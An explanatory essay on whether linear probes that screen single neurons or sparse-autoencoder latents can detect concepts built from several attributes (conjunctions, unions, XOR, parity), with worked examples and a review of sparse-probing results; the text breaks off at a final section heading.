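# Can Probes Detect Concepts in Language Models Whose Parts Carry Little Signal Alone?

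## Probes, screening and concepts made of several parts

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries in its internal activity. A researcher labels a set of inputs (for example, as French or not French), records the numbers the network computes on each one, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those numbers. If the classifier does well on inputs it was not trained on, the numbers carry information about the label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method for language models and describes it as a prominent way to analyse them, with known limitations.

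In a common variant, the researcher scores each component of the network separately against the concept's label and keeps the best. This is fast and can give a simple result, such as "this neuron is active on French text". But some concepts are combinations of attributes, and each attribute alone may carry little or no information about whether the combination is present. Scoring components one at a time could then miss every part of the concept.

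### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of layers that process every token, one layer after another. The numbers a model computes on a text are its activations. For each token, they include a long list called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it, so the list is a running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

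Inside a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix, passes each number in the result through a nonlinear function that flattens most negative values to nearly zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to write the result back. A neuron is one of the numbers just after the nonlinear function. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition, which makes sense because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, giving a neuron some chance of meaning something by itself. The coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, since one could rotate its axes and expect the model to work the same. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues,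 2020) instead counts any dimension of a representation as a neuron.

Even an actual neuron is often hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues examined one in a small model that is active on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. At most *m* directions can be perpendicular to one another in a space of *m* dimensions, so any larger set must include some that overlap, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains for a toy network. Overlap causes interference, because activity along one direction partly registers along another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks use superposition despite this interference when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

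Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the overlap. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a plain account of how they work. An encoder turns the model's activation vector **x** into a longer vector **z**, and a decoder tries to rebuild **x** from **z**. Training minimises

‖**x̂** − **x**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁,

where **x̂** is the rebuilt vector and the second term penalises the total size of the entries of **z**, so that most of them end up at zero on any one token. (Another design simply keeps the *K* largest entries and zeroes the rest.) Each coordinate of **z** is a latent, and the hope is that one latent matches one concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archived version of a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average. Neurons and latents are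 both units: single coordinates that a researcher can score alone.

### A small labelled dataset

Gurnee and colleagues built several of their datasets from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They took people's names and one recorded property (sex or gender, whether the person is alive, occupation, or type of athlete), then searched a large text corpus for passages that mention those people. They cut each passage to 128 tokens, ending with the name, and used each name at most three times per dataset. The probes read activations only at the surname, so they can rely less on first names to predict gender. The datasets for gender and living status have 6,000 passages each.

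Eight invented people are enough to show how everything works. The activations in the table are invented too, and belong to one imaginary neuron.

| Person | Living | Female | Occupation | Neuron's activation | Athlete of any kind | Living, female and a soccer player | Exactly one of living and female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | soccer player | 1.9 | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | basketball player | 2.1 | yes | no | no |
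| C | yes | no | soccer player | 1.6 | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | no | singer | 2.4 | no | no | yes |
| E | no | yes | soccer player | 0.1 | yes | no | yes |
| F | no | yes | singer | 0.6 | no | no | yes |
| G | no | no | soccer player | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| H | no | no | basketball player | 0.2 | yes | no | no |

A linear probe gives every unit a weight, adds up the weighted activations, and predicts "yes" when the sum passes a threshold. For the label "living", a probe that uses only the neuron in the table, with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 1, classifies all eight people correctly. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use at most *k* units, so this probe is 1-sparse. On real data, researchers usually report more than the share of correct predictions, because positive cases can be rare. Precision is the share of "yes" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share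 of positive cases that the probe finds. The F1 score is twice their product divided by their sum.

### Screening

Trying every set of *k* units would find the best *k*-sparse probe, but this is seldom possible. The largest model in Gurnee and colleagues' study, Pythia 6.9B, has 16,384 neurons in each layer, which makes about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion triples per layer. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

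In screening, the researcher avoids the search by scoring each unit against the label, keeping the *k* highest-scoring units, and training a fresh linear probe on those alone. Statisticians used this procedure long before anyone applied it to language models. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) calls it variable ranking and gives two reasons for its popularity: it only requires scoring each variable and sorting the scores, and it resists overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in a small sample for real ones. The paper defines the scores as applying to individual variables "independently of the context of others", which matters for concepts whose parts carry little signal alone.

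The simplest of three common scores is the mean difference, which is a unit's average activation on positive examples minus its average on negative ones. In the table, the neuron averages 2.0 on the living and 0.3 on the dead, so its mean difference for "living" is 1.7. A unit that is reliably lower on positive examples is just as informative, so rankings should use the absolute value of the difference.

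Mutual information measures how far knowing the unit's value reduces uncertainty about the label. For a unit with a few discrete values *x* and a label *y* it is

I = Σₓ Σᵧ P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

which is zero when unit and label are independent. With logarithms to base 2 it is one bit when the unit settles a fifty-fifty label completely. It picks up patterns to which the mean difference is blind. Suppose a unit has the value 1 on every negative example, 0 on half the positives and 2 on the other half. Both averages are 1 and the mean difference vanishes, yet the value gives the label away every time and the mutual information is one bit. The drawback is estimation: real activations are continuous, and their probabilities are hard to estimate from a sample.

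The remaining score comes from a linear probe trained on all the units with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total absolute size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. A unit's score is the absolute size of its weight. This is not strictly a score of the unit alone, because each weight depends on which other units are in the fit. Durrani and colleagues rank neurons in a similar way and also fit the first probe on all neurons, but they add an L2 penalty (on squared weights) that lets the probe spread weight across groups of neurons.

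How much of that advantage remains depends on which neurons are removed before the probes are trained. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues first cut every layer to the 1,024 neurons with the highest mean difference, then trained their penalised probes on those. In Pythia 6.9B this discards about 94 percent of each layer. A neuron with no mean difference of its own was almost certain to be discarded, even if the penalised probes might have credited it for what it adds in combination with other neurons.

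### Three ways to combine attributes

A union is true when at least one of its parts is true. "Athlete" is an example: soccer players, basketball players and ice hockey players all count. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active on the names of particular types of athlete, so a probe could detect athletes in general by adding several such neurons together. (On closer inspection most of these turned out to be neurons for anything to do with the sport, and the hockey one seemed to be a neuron for Canada.)

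A conjunction is true only when all its parts are true. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which describes only person A in the table. They thought a model would more naturally represent such a person with three separate neurons, for living, female and soccer, than with a dedicated one. In that case, a 1-sparse probe would do badly and a 3-sparse probe would do well. They presented this as a likely picture, not as a measurement.

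Probes also do poorly with one neuron and well with several when a single feature lies in superposition across neurons that each take part in many other features. Checking which neurons are active together distinguishes a union from this case. Only one of the athlete neurons is active for any given athlete, whereas neurons that jointly carry one feature are active together. This check fails for conjunctions, because their parts are also active together.

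Parity is true when an odd number of its parts are true. With two parts it is XOR ("exactly one of the two"), and in ordinary life it usually takes the form of a mismatch. For example, an editor looking for out-of-date biographies could check whether the text uses the present tense and whether the person is alive. The entry needs correcting when exactly one of these is true, so the editor can't tell from either one alone. The last column of the table applies the same rule to "living" and "female", a pairing that has no practical use but is easy to check by eye.

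These rules differ greatly in how much signal they provide to a single-unit score, from a good deal for many unions to none for parity over balanced, independent attributes.

### Decoded, computed, used

A successful probe shows that a classifier can decode the combination from the model's activations. Whether the model computed the combination and whether it uses it are separate questions, so the probe's success is not enough to conclude that the model "has" the concept.

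A probe can decode a conjunction even when the model has not joined its parts, because decoding requires only a good score on fresh examples. Suppose a layer has three units that equal 1 for living, female and soccer player and 0 otherwise. A linear probe with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5 picks out person A perfectly, but the conjunction exists only in the probe's threshold. Gurnee and colleagues similarly warn that if a model represents "red" and "triangle" as two directions, a linear probe on their sum may seem to reveal a feature for red triangles. The opposite error is also possible. *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by Olah (2023), describes a code with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape. A linear probe can easily detect "red" by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, although nothing in the code represents red in general.

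More powerful probes make the problem worse. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that a larger probe may learn the task itself, so its accuracy reflects its own training and is weak evidence about the model. Durrani and colleagues guard against this with a control task. They assign labels to words at random, train the same kind of probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from the real task's accuracy. A probe that does well on random labels is memorising them. The control would not catch the probe that adds three informative units and applies a threshold, because that probe has memorised nothing.

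Showing that a model computed a conjunction requires finding the step that joins the parts. A single neuron can perform this step. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, a neuron that outputs max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) is active only when both are 1. Parity is different because no threshold on a weighted sum of *x* and *y* can separate "exactly one" from "both or neither". A linear probe that decodes parity must therefore use something in the activations besides the two parts. This is some evidence that the model performed a nonlinear step, though the step may have served another purpose.

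The standard causal test of whether a model uses a unit is ablation, which means setting the unit to zero and seeing what changes. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated a single French neuron in a 70-million-parameter model, the model's prediction loss on French text rose by 8 percent on average. Ablating one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. They also ablated individual neurons that tracked gender, occupation and living status, the attributes in the running case, and this hardly changed the models' ability to classify people by these properties. Perhaps the models had worked out the facts earlier and these neurons only reflected the result, or perhaps other neurons carried the same information and compensated. Either way, the accuracy of a probe on those neurons could not have shown whether the models relied on them.

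### The dispute

Researchers disagree about how often a concept worth detecting cannot be detected from its individual parts, and recent measurements are mixed. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, kept or removed sets of latents and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. Across 18 pairings of model and behaviour, adding up separate effects left less unexplained for latents than for rotated coordinates of the same space, which supports treating latents one by one. But on five harder benchmarks, predictions that included pairwise interactions led to better combinations of latents than predictions without them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced linear probes back to individual features from transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders, and found a strong link for toxicity but weak and noisy ones for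 sentiment and reasoning. There are four positions on how to build a detector. The first is to screen single units and accept what this misses. The second is to train a linear probe on the whole layer without selecting units. The third is to build interactions into the detector, for instance as products of units. The fourth is to detect each part separately and combine the answers by an explicit rule. All four start from a concept that somebody has already named and labelled, and researchers also disagree about whether anyone can find a combination without that help.

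## How much signal a rule leaves in each of its parts

How well screening works on a combination depends on the rule and on how often each of its parts is true in the labelled data. The effect of both can be calculated without agreeing on how to build a detector. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose for now that each part has its own unit, which equals 1 when the part is true and 0 when it is false.

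### Conjunctions

Let part *i* of a conjunction be true of a share pᵢ of the data, and let P be the share on which the whole conjunction is true. If the parts are independent, P is the product of their rates. Every part is true on every positive example, so part *i* averages 1 there. The negatives make up 1 − P of the data, and part *i* is true on pᵢ − P of it without the conjunction being true. The mean difference is therefore

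1 − (pᵢ − P)/(1 − P) = (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − P).

This is above zero for any part that is sometimes false. Correlation between the parts changes P but not the formula, so it cannot reduce a part's signal to zero.

In the earlier table of eight invented people, each of the eight combinations of "living", "female" and "soccer player" occurs exactly once, so the three properties are independent. Only person A has all three. "Living" is true of A and of three of the other seven people, so its mean difference is 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, or about 0.57. Its mutual information with the label is about 0.14 bits, out of the 0.54 bits needed to determine the label.

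A single part is a poor detector, though. Predicting "yes" for every living person finds A but also gives three false alarms, for a precision of 1/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.4. No other use of one part does better. Requiring two parts raises F1 to 0.67, and summing all three with a threshold between 2 and 3 detects the rule exactly. A 1-sparse probe can therefore fail on a conjunction even when every part scores well. A researcher who keeps enough of the high-scoring parts will still recover the rule.

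Real activations are noisier than zeros and ones. If a unit's activation depends on the label only through its own attribute, the unit's mean difference for the rule equals the unit's mean difference for the attribute times the attribute's mean difference for the rule. The neuron in the table has a mean difference of 1.7 for "living", so its expected mean difference for the conjunction is 1.7 × 4/7, or about 0.97. The actual figure is 0.86, which differs because the average for the positive class comes from only one person.

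Within one conjunction, only the term 1 − pᵢ differs from part to part, so the mean difference ranks the parts by how rare they are. A part that is nearly always true can therefore have a very small mean difference. Suppose a rule requires English text, which makes up 99 percent of the data, and two other attributes, each present in 10 percent. The conjunction is then true of about 1 percent of the data. The two rare parts each have a mean difference of 0.91, and "English" has one of 0.01.

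A dataset of 6,000 passages would contain about 60 positives for this rule. With so few positives, an irrelevant unit that is active half the time would typically have a mean difference of about 0.065 in either direction by chance, and most such units would outrank "English". Dividing each score by the unit's spread, as the Pearson correlation coefficient does, hardly helps, because the correlation for "English" is about 0.010, while chance typically produces about 0.013.

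A detector that leaves out "English" is still right in 99 percent of its "yes" predictions on the same data, but the omission matters when the detector is used on a multilingual corpus. A part this common also carries more signal if the whole conjunction is common. For example, when three parts are each true of 99 percent of the data, each has a mean difference of 0.34.

The choice of score matters more as conjunctions get longer. With fair, independent parts, the mean difference never falls below one half, but mutual information roughly halves with each added part, from 0.14 bits with three parts to 0.001 bits with ten. Mutual information shrinks because it averages over all the data, nearly all of which is negative, while the mean difference compares the two groups regardless of their size. Sampling equal numbers of positives and negatives leaves the three-part rule's mean difference at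 4/7 but raises its mutual information to 0.37 bits.

Choosing the negatives by hand changes how much signal each part carries. A researcher may want near misses, in which exactly one part is false, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising easy cases. If the near misses are spread evenly over *k* parts, each part is true on all but 1/*k* of the negatives, so its mean difference is 1/*k*. For a ten-part rule, that is 0.1 instead of 0.5. The choice of dataset can therefore greatly weaken the signal in each part of a conjunction, but it removes a part's signal entirely only if that part is true of every example.

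In a union, by contrast, no part is true on a negative example, so the mean difference of a part is pᵢ/Q, where Q is the share of the data on which the union holds. Each part carries some signal, but that signal shrinks as the union gains parts. If "athlete" covered twenty equally common sports and nobody played two, each sport would have a mean difference of 0.05.

### XOR and balanced data

For the label "exactly one of living and female", the four positive people in the table are C, D, E and F. Two of them are living and two are dead, and the four negatives split the same way, so "living" has a mean difference of zero. Learning that somebody is alive leaves the odds of a positive label at one to one, so the mutual information is also zero. By symmetry, both measures are zero for "female" too. The table's neuron, which tracks "living" well, averages 1.175 on the positives and 1.125 on the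 negatives, and the gap of 0.05 is noise.

A linear probe cannot classify all four combinations correctly, even when given both parts. It would need weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a threshold *t* such that *w*₁ and *w*₂ each exceed *t*, while 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ do not. Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2*t*, but adding the other two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ at most 2*t*. The probe therefore gets at least one combination wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75 percent when the four are equally common.

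A probe reaches that ceiling by misclassifying one combination, for example by predicting "yes" whenever either part is true. A trained probe may do worse. Logistic regression is a common way to fit linear probes, and when the four combinations are equally common, its best fit sets both weights to zero and gives every example a probability of one half. Adding a unit that is active when both parts are true would remove the ceiling, since XOR equals the sum of the parts minus twice their product.

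XOR does leave signal in each part when the parts are rare. Suppose each part is true of 10 percent of the data, independently of the other. Exactly one is true in 18 percent of cases and both in only 1 percent, so XOR is nearly the same rule as OR. Each part averages 0.5 on the positives and 0.012 on the negatives, a mean difference of about 0.49. The table shows how quickly the signal grows as the two rates move away from one half.

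| Rate of each part | Share of positives | Mean difference of each part | Mutual information of each part (bits) | Best accuracy of a linear probe on both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 80% |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 99% |

At a rate of 0.1, a part of an XOR has more mutual information with the label than a part of the fair three-way conjunction. Even at a rate of 0.45, 6,000 examples would be enough to distinguish the parts from irrelevant units, whose differences by chance would be around 0.013. The parts could still rank below other units that correlate with the label for unrelated reasons.

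The probe that reaches 99 percent accuracy on rare parts is detecting OR, so it is wrong every time both parts are true. Its high average accuracy is therefore misleading if those cases matter.

When the two rates differ, one part can vanish while the other stays visible. For independent parts with rates *p* and *q*, and with *r* = *p* + *q* − 2*pq* as the share of positives, the mean difference of the part with rate *p* is

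*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*q*) / [*r*(1 − *r*)].

The factor 1 − 2*q* depends on how often the other part is true, so a part has a mean difference of zero when its partner is true half the time, whatever its own rate. If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.5, the mean difference is zero for the rare part and 0.8 for the balanced part. Screening would keep the balanced part, which alone agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, but would have no reason to keep the rare one.

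Suppose a rule holds when exactly one of its two parts is true. The two parts' averages therefore add up to 1 on the positives. On the negatives, the parts are both true or both false, so their averages are equal. If neither part's average differs between positives and negatives, all four averages must be one half. So for neither part to carry signal alone, each must be true of exactly half the data, even if the parts are correlated.

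Text collected without any such design will seldom meet this condition. In the earlier example of out-of-date biographies, an entry is marked for correction when its tense doesn't match whether the person is alive. Most mismatches would be dead people whose pages were never updated from the present tense, since living people described in the past tense are presumably much rarer. Tense alone would then help predict the label. But a researcher might well collect equal numbers of all four combinations to stop a probe from relying on tense, and in that dataset neither part would carry any signal alone. If screening fails there, it has failed to detect the rule, but the result is little evidence of how screening would do on ordinary text.

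### Other rules

There is a general way to read off the marginal signal of any rule. Write each part as *xᵢ* = −1 when it is true and +1 when it is false. Every rule then has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of products of the parts, with one product for each subset of them. Mathematicians call this the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function, and it is the opening topic of the lectures by O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. With 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, the two-part rules are

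AND = ¼ − ¼*x*₁ − ¼*x*₂ + ¼*x*₁*x*₂

XOR = ½ − ½*x*₁*x*₂.

*Bipartite Perfect Matching as a Real Polynomial* (2020) points out that each product is a parity, because it equals −1 exactly when an odd number of its members are true. The expansion therefore breaks a rule into parities of different sizes.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines the weight on a product, for fair, independent bits, as the average of the label times that product over all combinations of the parts. For a single part, this weight is the chance of a positive label when the part is false minus the chance when it is true, divided by two. Dividing this first-order weight by −2*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of positives, gives the mean difference, so the weight is the marginal signal up to a scale factor. XOR has no first-order terms, so its parts carry no marginal signal.

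The squared weights, excluding the constant, add up to the variance of the label, so we can calculate what share of the variance comes from single parts. The shares for rules over three fair parts are as follows.

| Rule | Mean difference of each part | Mutual information of each part (bits) | Share of variance from single parts | Best accuracy of a linear probe on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
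| All three (AND) | 0.57 | 0.14 | 43% | 100% |
| At least one (OR) | 0.57 | 0.14 | 43% | 100% |
| At least two (majority) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 75% | 100% |
| Exactly one | −0.27 | 0.05 | 20% | 88% |
| An odd number (parity) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 75% |

"Exactly one" and parity are the same rule when there are two parts. With three parts, they differ when all three are true, because three is an odd number. Each part of "exactly one" then carries some negative signal, meaning the label is less likely when that part is true.

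A small first-order share of variance does not imply that a linear probe will fail. For a conjunction of *k* fair parts, the share is *k*/(2ᵏ − 1), which is about 1 percent for ten parts. A weighted sum of the parts would predict almost none of the variation in the label, but the same sum with a threshold classifies every case correctly. For parity over fair, independent parts, the share is zero and the probe does fail. Its accuracy cannot exceed 75 percent for any number of parts from two up, because the combinations of part values divide into groups of four that each form a two-part XOR, and a linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly.

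*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) gives the overlap between two parities as the product of the means of the parts that belong to only one of them. When every part is balanced, those means are all zero and different parities do not overlap. For a parity over independent parts, the overlap with any one part is the product of 1 − 2*pⱼ* over all the others, so a single balanced part among the others removes that part's signal. Unbalanced parts also weaken the signal, because each factor is smaller than 1 in size. Rare parts therefore keep much more signal in a short parity than in a long one. At a rate of 0.1, the parts of a two-way parity have a mean difference of 0.49, and those of a ten-way parity have one of 0.05.

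### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The Fourier expansion describes a rule through averages. Partial information decomposition asks a related question in bits: of everything two units say about a label, how much is available from one of them only, how much from either, and how much only from both together? The answers are called unique, redundant and synergistic information. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, trace the method to Williams and Beer, who introduced it in 2010. For units *X*₁ and *X*₂ and label *Y*, the quantities satisfy

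I(*X*₁; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁

I(*X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₂

I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic.

For XOR over two fair, independent parts, the left side of each of the first two lines is zero. Redundant and unique information can't be negative, so they must all be zero too. The two parts together determine the one-bit label, so the whole bit is synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses the same fact in a small example. One variable is a random bit XORed with a second random bit, the other is the second bit, and both are needed to recover the first bit.

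Most rules are less clear-cut because, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) observe in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, these are three equations with four unknowns. Someone has to define one unknown before the others can be calculated, and the choice of definition changes how much synergy a rule has. In a conjunction of two independent, fair parts, each part alone carries 0.31 bits about the label, and the two together carry 0.81. One common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single-part figures, here 0.31, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. It may seem odd that independent parts share any information about the label. If their redundancy had to be zero, each part would have 0.31 bits of its own, and synergy would fall to 0.19 bits.

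Halder and colleagues and Xiu and colleagues both use a definition of synergy by Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), which also gives 0.5 bits for this conjunction. The definition compares the real joint distribution with all those that preserve each unit's relation to the label but may change how the units relate to one another. Synergy is how much more information the units jointly carry about the label in the real distribution than in the one where they carry the least. Screening scores each unit alone, and such a score depends only on that unit's relation to the label. No set of these scores can distinguish the two distributions, so screening cannot detect synergy.

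Interaction information is a simpler measure that does not depend on how redundancy and synergy are defined. It is the information one unit gives about the label minus the information it gives once the other unit is known, which equals redundancy minus synergy. It is −0.19 bits for the conjunction and −1 bit for XOR. Because redundancy and synergy cancel, a value of zero may mean that neither is present or that both are present in equal amounts. Xiu and colleagues consider the measure hard to interpret because it can be negative.

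The dispute over definitions has no obvious end. Riedl and Rosas report that many definitions agree in practice but that some of the properties their inventors wanted are incompatible, and they conclude that researchers must choose a definition to suit the data and the problem. The number of terms in a decomposition also grows faster than exponentially with the number of units, and a full decomposition is intractable for six or more.

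Under any of these definitions, synergy does not measure how hard a rule is for a linear probe to detect. The two-part conjunction has up to half a bit of synergy, but a weighted sum with a threshold still detects it perfectly. Synergy between attributes and a label also doesn't show that a model has combined the attributes, because it depends only on the rule and the data. It differs from the synergy that researchers have measured between components inside language models.

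### Older results on selecting variables

Guyon and Elisseeff asked whether it is safe to discard the least promising variables before fitting a method that considers the rest together. Gurnee and colleagues later did this when they cut each layer to 1,024 neurons. Guyon and Elisseeff answered with two constructed examples, in which a variable that looks unpromising alone is useful for quite different reasons.

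One example is XOR with noise. The points come from four clusters at the corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same label. The two classes overlap completely along either axis, but a curved or broken boundary separates them easily in the plane. The paper notes that the problem extends to parity over any number of variables.

In the other example, only one variable is useless alone, and it still helps a linear classifier. The two classes have different averages on one axis and identical averages on the other, but within each class the two variables rise and fall together. The useless variable therefore contains noise that is also present in the useful one, and a classifier can subtract that noise. Something similar could happen under superposition. For example, one neuron's activation might be 1 for a living person plus 1 for any text about sport, while another's is 1 for text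 about sport and 0 otherwise. If sport is equally common among the living and the dead, the sport neuron alone carries no signal for "living". If each attribute also occurs in half the texts, the mixed neuron alone identifies the living with at most 75 percent accuracy. Subtracting the sport neuron's activation from the mixed neuron's gives the right answer every time.

So a unit may have no marginal signal and still belong in a linear probe. Screening fails here because the selection step drops the unit, and fitting a linear probe to all the units could fix this. The same fix would not work for a balanced XOR unless some other unit already carried the combination.

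Screening can also choose badly when every unit has a good score and the units are independent within each class. The information theorist Thomas Cover published a two-page note on this in 1974, titled *The Best Two Independent Measurements are Not the Two Best* (listed in Stanford University's *Publications of Thomas M. Cover*). Suppose half the examples are positive. Two units are each active on 80 percent of the positives and 20 percent of the negatives, and two others are each active on half the positives and none of the negatives. Alone, each unit in the first pair classifies with 80 percent accuracy, and each in the second pair with 75 percent.

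If a researcher can keep only two units and ranks them by accuracy, they will choose the pair whose units each score 80 percent. But when those two units disagree, their evidence cancels, so the pair is no more accurate than either unit alone. The other pair misses a positive only when both units are silent, which happens for a quarter of the positives, so its accuracy is 87.5 percent. Ranking by mean difference also selects the worse pair, whose units each have a difference of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the units in the better pair. Ranking by mutual information happens to select the better pair here, with 0.31 bits per unit compared with 0.28.

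Changing the score or the order of selection does not remove the problem in general. *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem* (Cover and Van Campenhout, 1977) proves that any ranking of sets of measurements by probability of error can occur with two normally distributed classes, provided that adding a measurement never makes a set worse. The best pair may therefore consist of the two worst single measurements, and the best triple may leave out both members of the best pair. The paper concludes that no known procedure that picks measurements in sequence without trying all the sets is optimal.

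The classes in their construction have the same covariance matrix, and the best possible classifier for such classes is linear. Their result is therefore evidence against choosing a few units by their scores, but not against linear probes in general. It is also a worst-case result, which proves that such arrangements exist but doesn't estimate how often the units of a neural network come close to them.

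## The case for screening single units

A defender of screening can reply that trained language models may seldom contain the special arrangements of units that Cover and Van Campenhout's worst cases need. A concept that comes up often in text tends to have its own unit, even when the concept is a combination, and a single-unit score will find that unit. Without such a unit, the parts of most rules still carry some marginal signal, and even the parts of rules like XOR carry some unless the data are balanced. Screening also takes little compute and produces a short list of units that a person can inspect one at a time.

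### Combinations with their own neurons

Much of the evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who probed for more than 100 features of text in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a parliamentary speech, the programming language of a source file, parts of speech, capital letters, LaTeX commands and facts about people. Some features seemed to have their own neurons. In the middle layers, for example, some neurons were active almost only on French, on code in the language Go, or on documents from the US patent office. The Go neuron was active on the word "return" only in Go code, even though many programming languages use that word.

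Compound words are a better test than French text, because being in French is a single attribute, while "social security" means something that neither "social" nor "security" means alone and is two tokens in the Pythia models. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such pairs. For each pair they collected 2,000 short passages ending in the pair, 4,000 in which the first word came before some other word, and 4,000 in which the second word came after some other word. They probed only the last token.

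The negatives in this dataset are all near misses for a conjunction of two parts, and each part is true of half of them. A neuron that tracked only "security" would therefore have a mean difference of 0.5. As a detector of "social security", it would have a recall of 1, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 score of 0.5. The researchers found many single neurons that classified the passages almost perfectly. They show three neurons from one layer that are active on "social security" and mostly inactive when only one of the two words appears. A probe's threshold cannot create that pattern, so the model must have combined the words at or before this layer. The activations don't show whether the model relies on these particular neurons.

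Each of the three neurons is also active on many unrelated phrases, and on some of them more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other pair of tokens in the sample. Sharing neurons does little harm because only one two-word phrase can end at each token, so two phrases that share a neuron never activate it at the same position.

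Another test supports scoring neurons rather than arbitrary directions. In the early layers of Pythia 1B, the researchers compared the 50 neurons that best predicted a compound word with the 50 best coordinates after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The neurons predicted better, whereas the two sets should have done equally well if the neurons had no special role.

Some concepts could not be detected well from a small set of neurons. Sparse probes did poorly on a dataset of true and false factual statements, and accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 percent in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected whether a statement was unexpected to the model rather than whether it was false.

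### Better selection, after a filter

Gurnee and colleagues also developed two ways of choosing neurons jointly instead of scoring each one alone. The faster is adaptive thresholding. It starts by training a logistic regression probe on a large set of neurons, with L1 and L2 penalties on the weights. It then drops the neurons with the smallest absolute weights, retrains the probe on the rest, and repeats this on a fixed schedule, which ran from 256 neurons down to one in the experiments on model size. Because each round refits the weights, a neuron can rise in the ranking when another that carried the same information is dropped.

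Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best set of *k* neurons. It uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises examples on the wrong side of the threshold or too close to it, with at most *k* nonzero weights. The solver uses cutting planes. For any one set of neurons, it can compute the lowest possible loss and a lower bound on the loss of every other set. It then moves to the set with the lowest loss allowed by the bounds so far, computes the true loss there, and adds another bound. Once the bounds rule out any loss lower than the best already found, the solver has proved that the set with that loss is optimal, without trying all the others.

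The comparison of selection methods came out well for simple screening. These are average F1 scores over all models and features, taking the best layer for each:

| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 8 neurons | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32 |
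| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 |

No method beats the mean difference with one neuron. With eight, the L1 probe is ahead by 0.016, a small gap given that the mean difference runs about 180 times faster than the optimal search. The gap widens as the number of neurons *k* grows, as we would expect if screening tends to pick several neurons that carry the same information.

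But every method in the table chose from neurons that had already passed a screen. Most methods used the cut to 1,024 neurons per layer described earlier, but optimal sparse probing used only the top 50. In a layer of Pythia 6.9B, that leaves 1,225 of the 134 million possible pairs. Any proof of optimality applies only to those 50 neurons and the chosen strength of L2 penalty, and the solver often reached its 60-second limit before completing one.

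So the table cannot show what a neuron without a mean difference of its own would have added. The filter would probably discard the noise-cancelling sport neuron from the earlier example, and the solver could then prove that a set is optimal among the remaining neurons even though a set containing the discarded one would be better. The filter may also raise the random baseline's score, if the baseline's neurons came from the top 1,024 too. Since most of the features are single attributes, a good average is little evidence of how well screening works on combinations.

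### The living female soccer player

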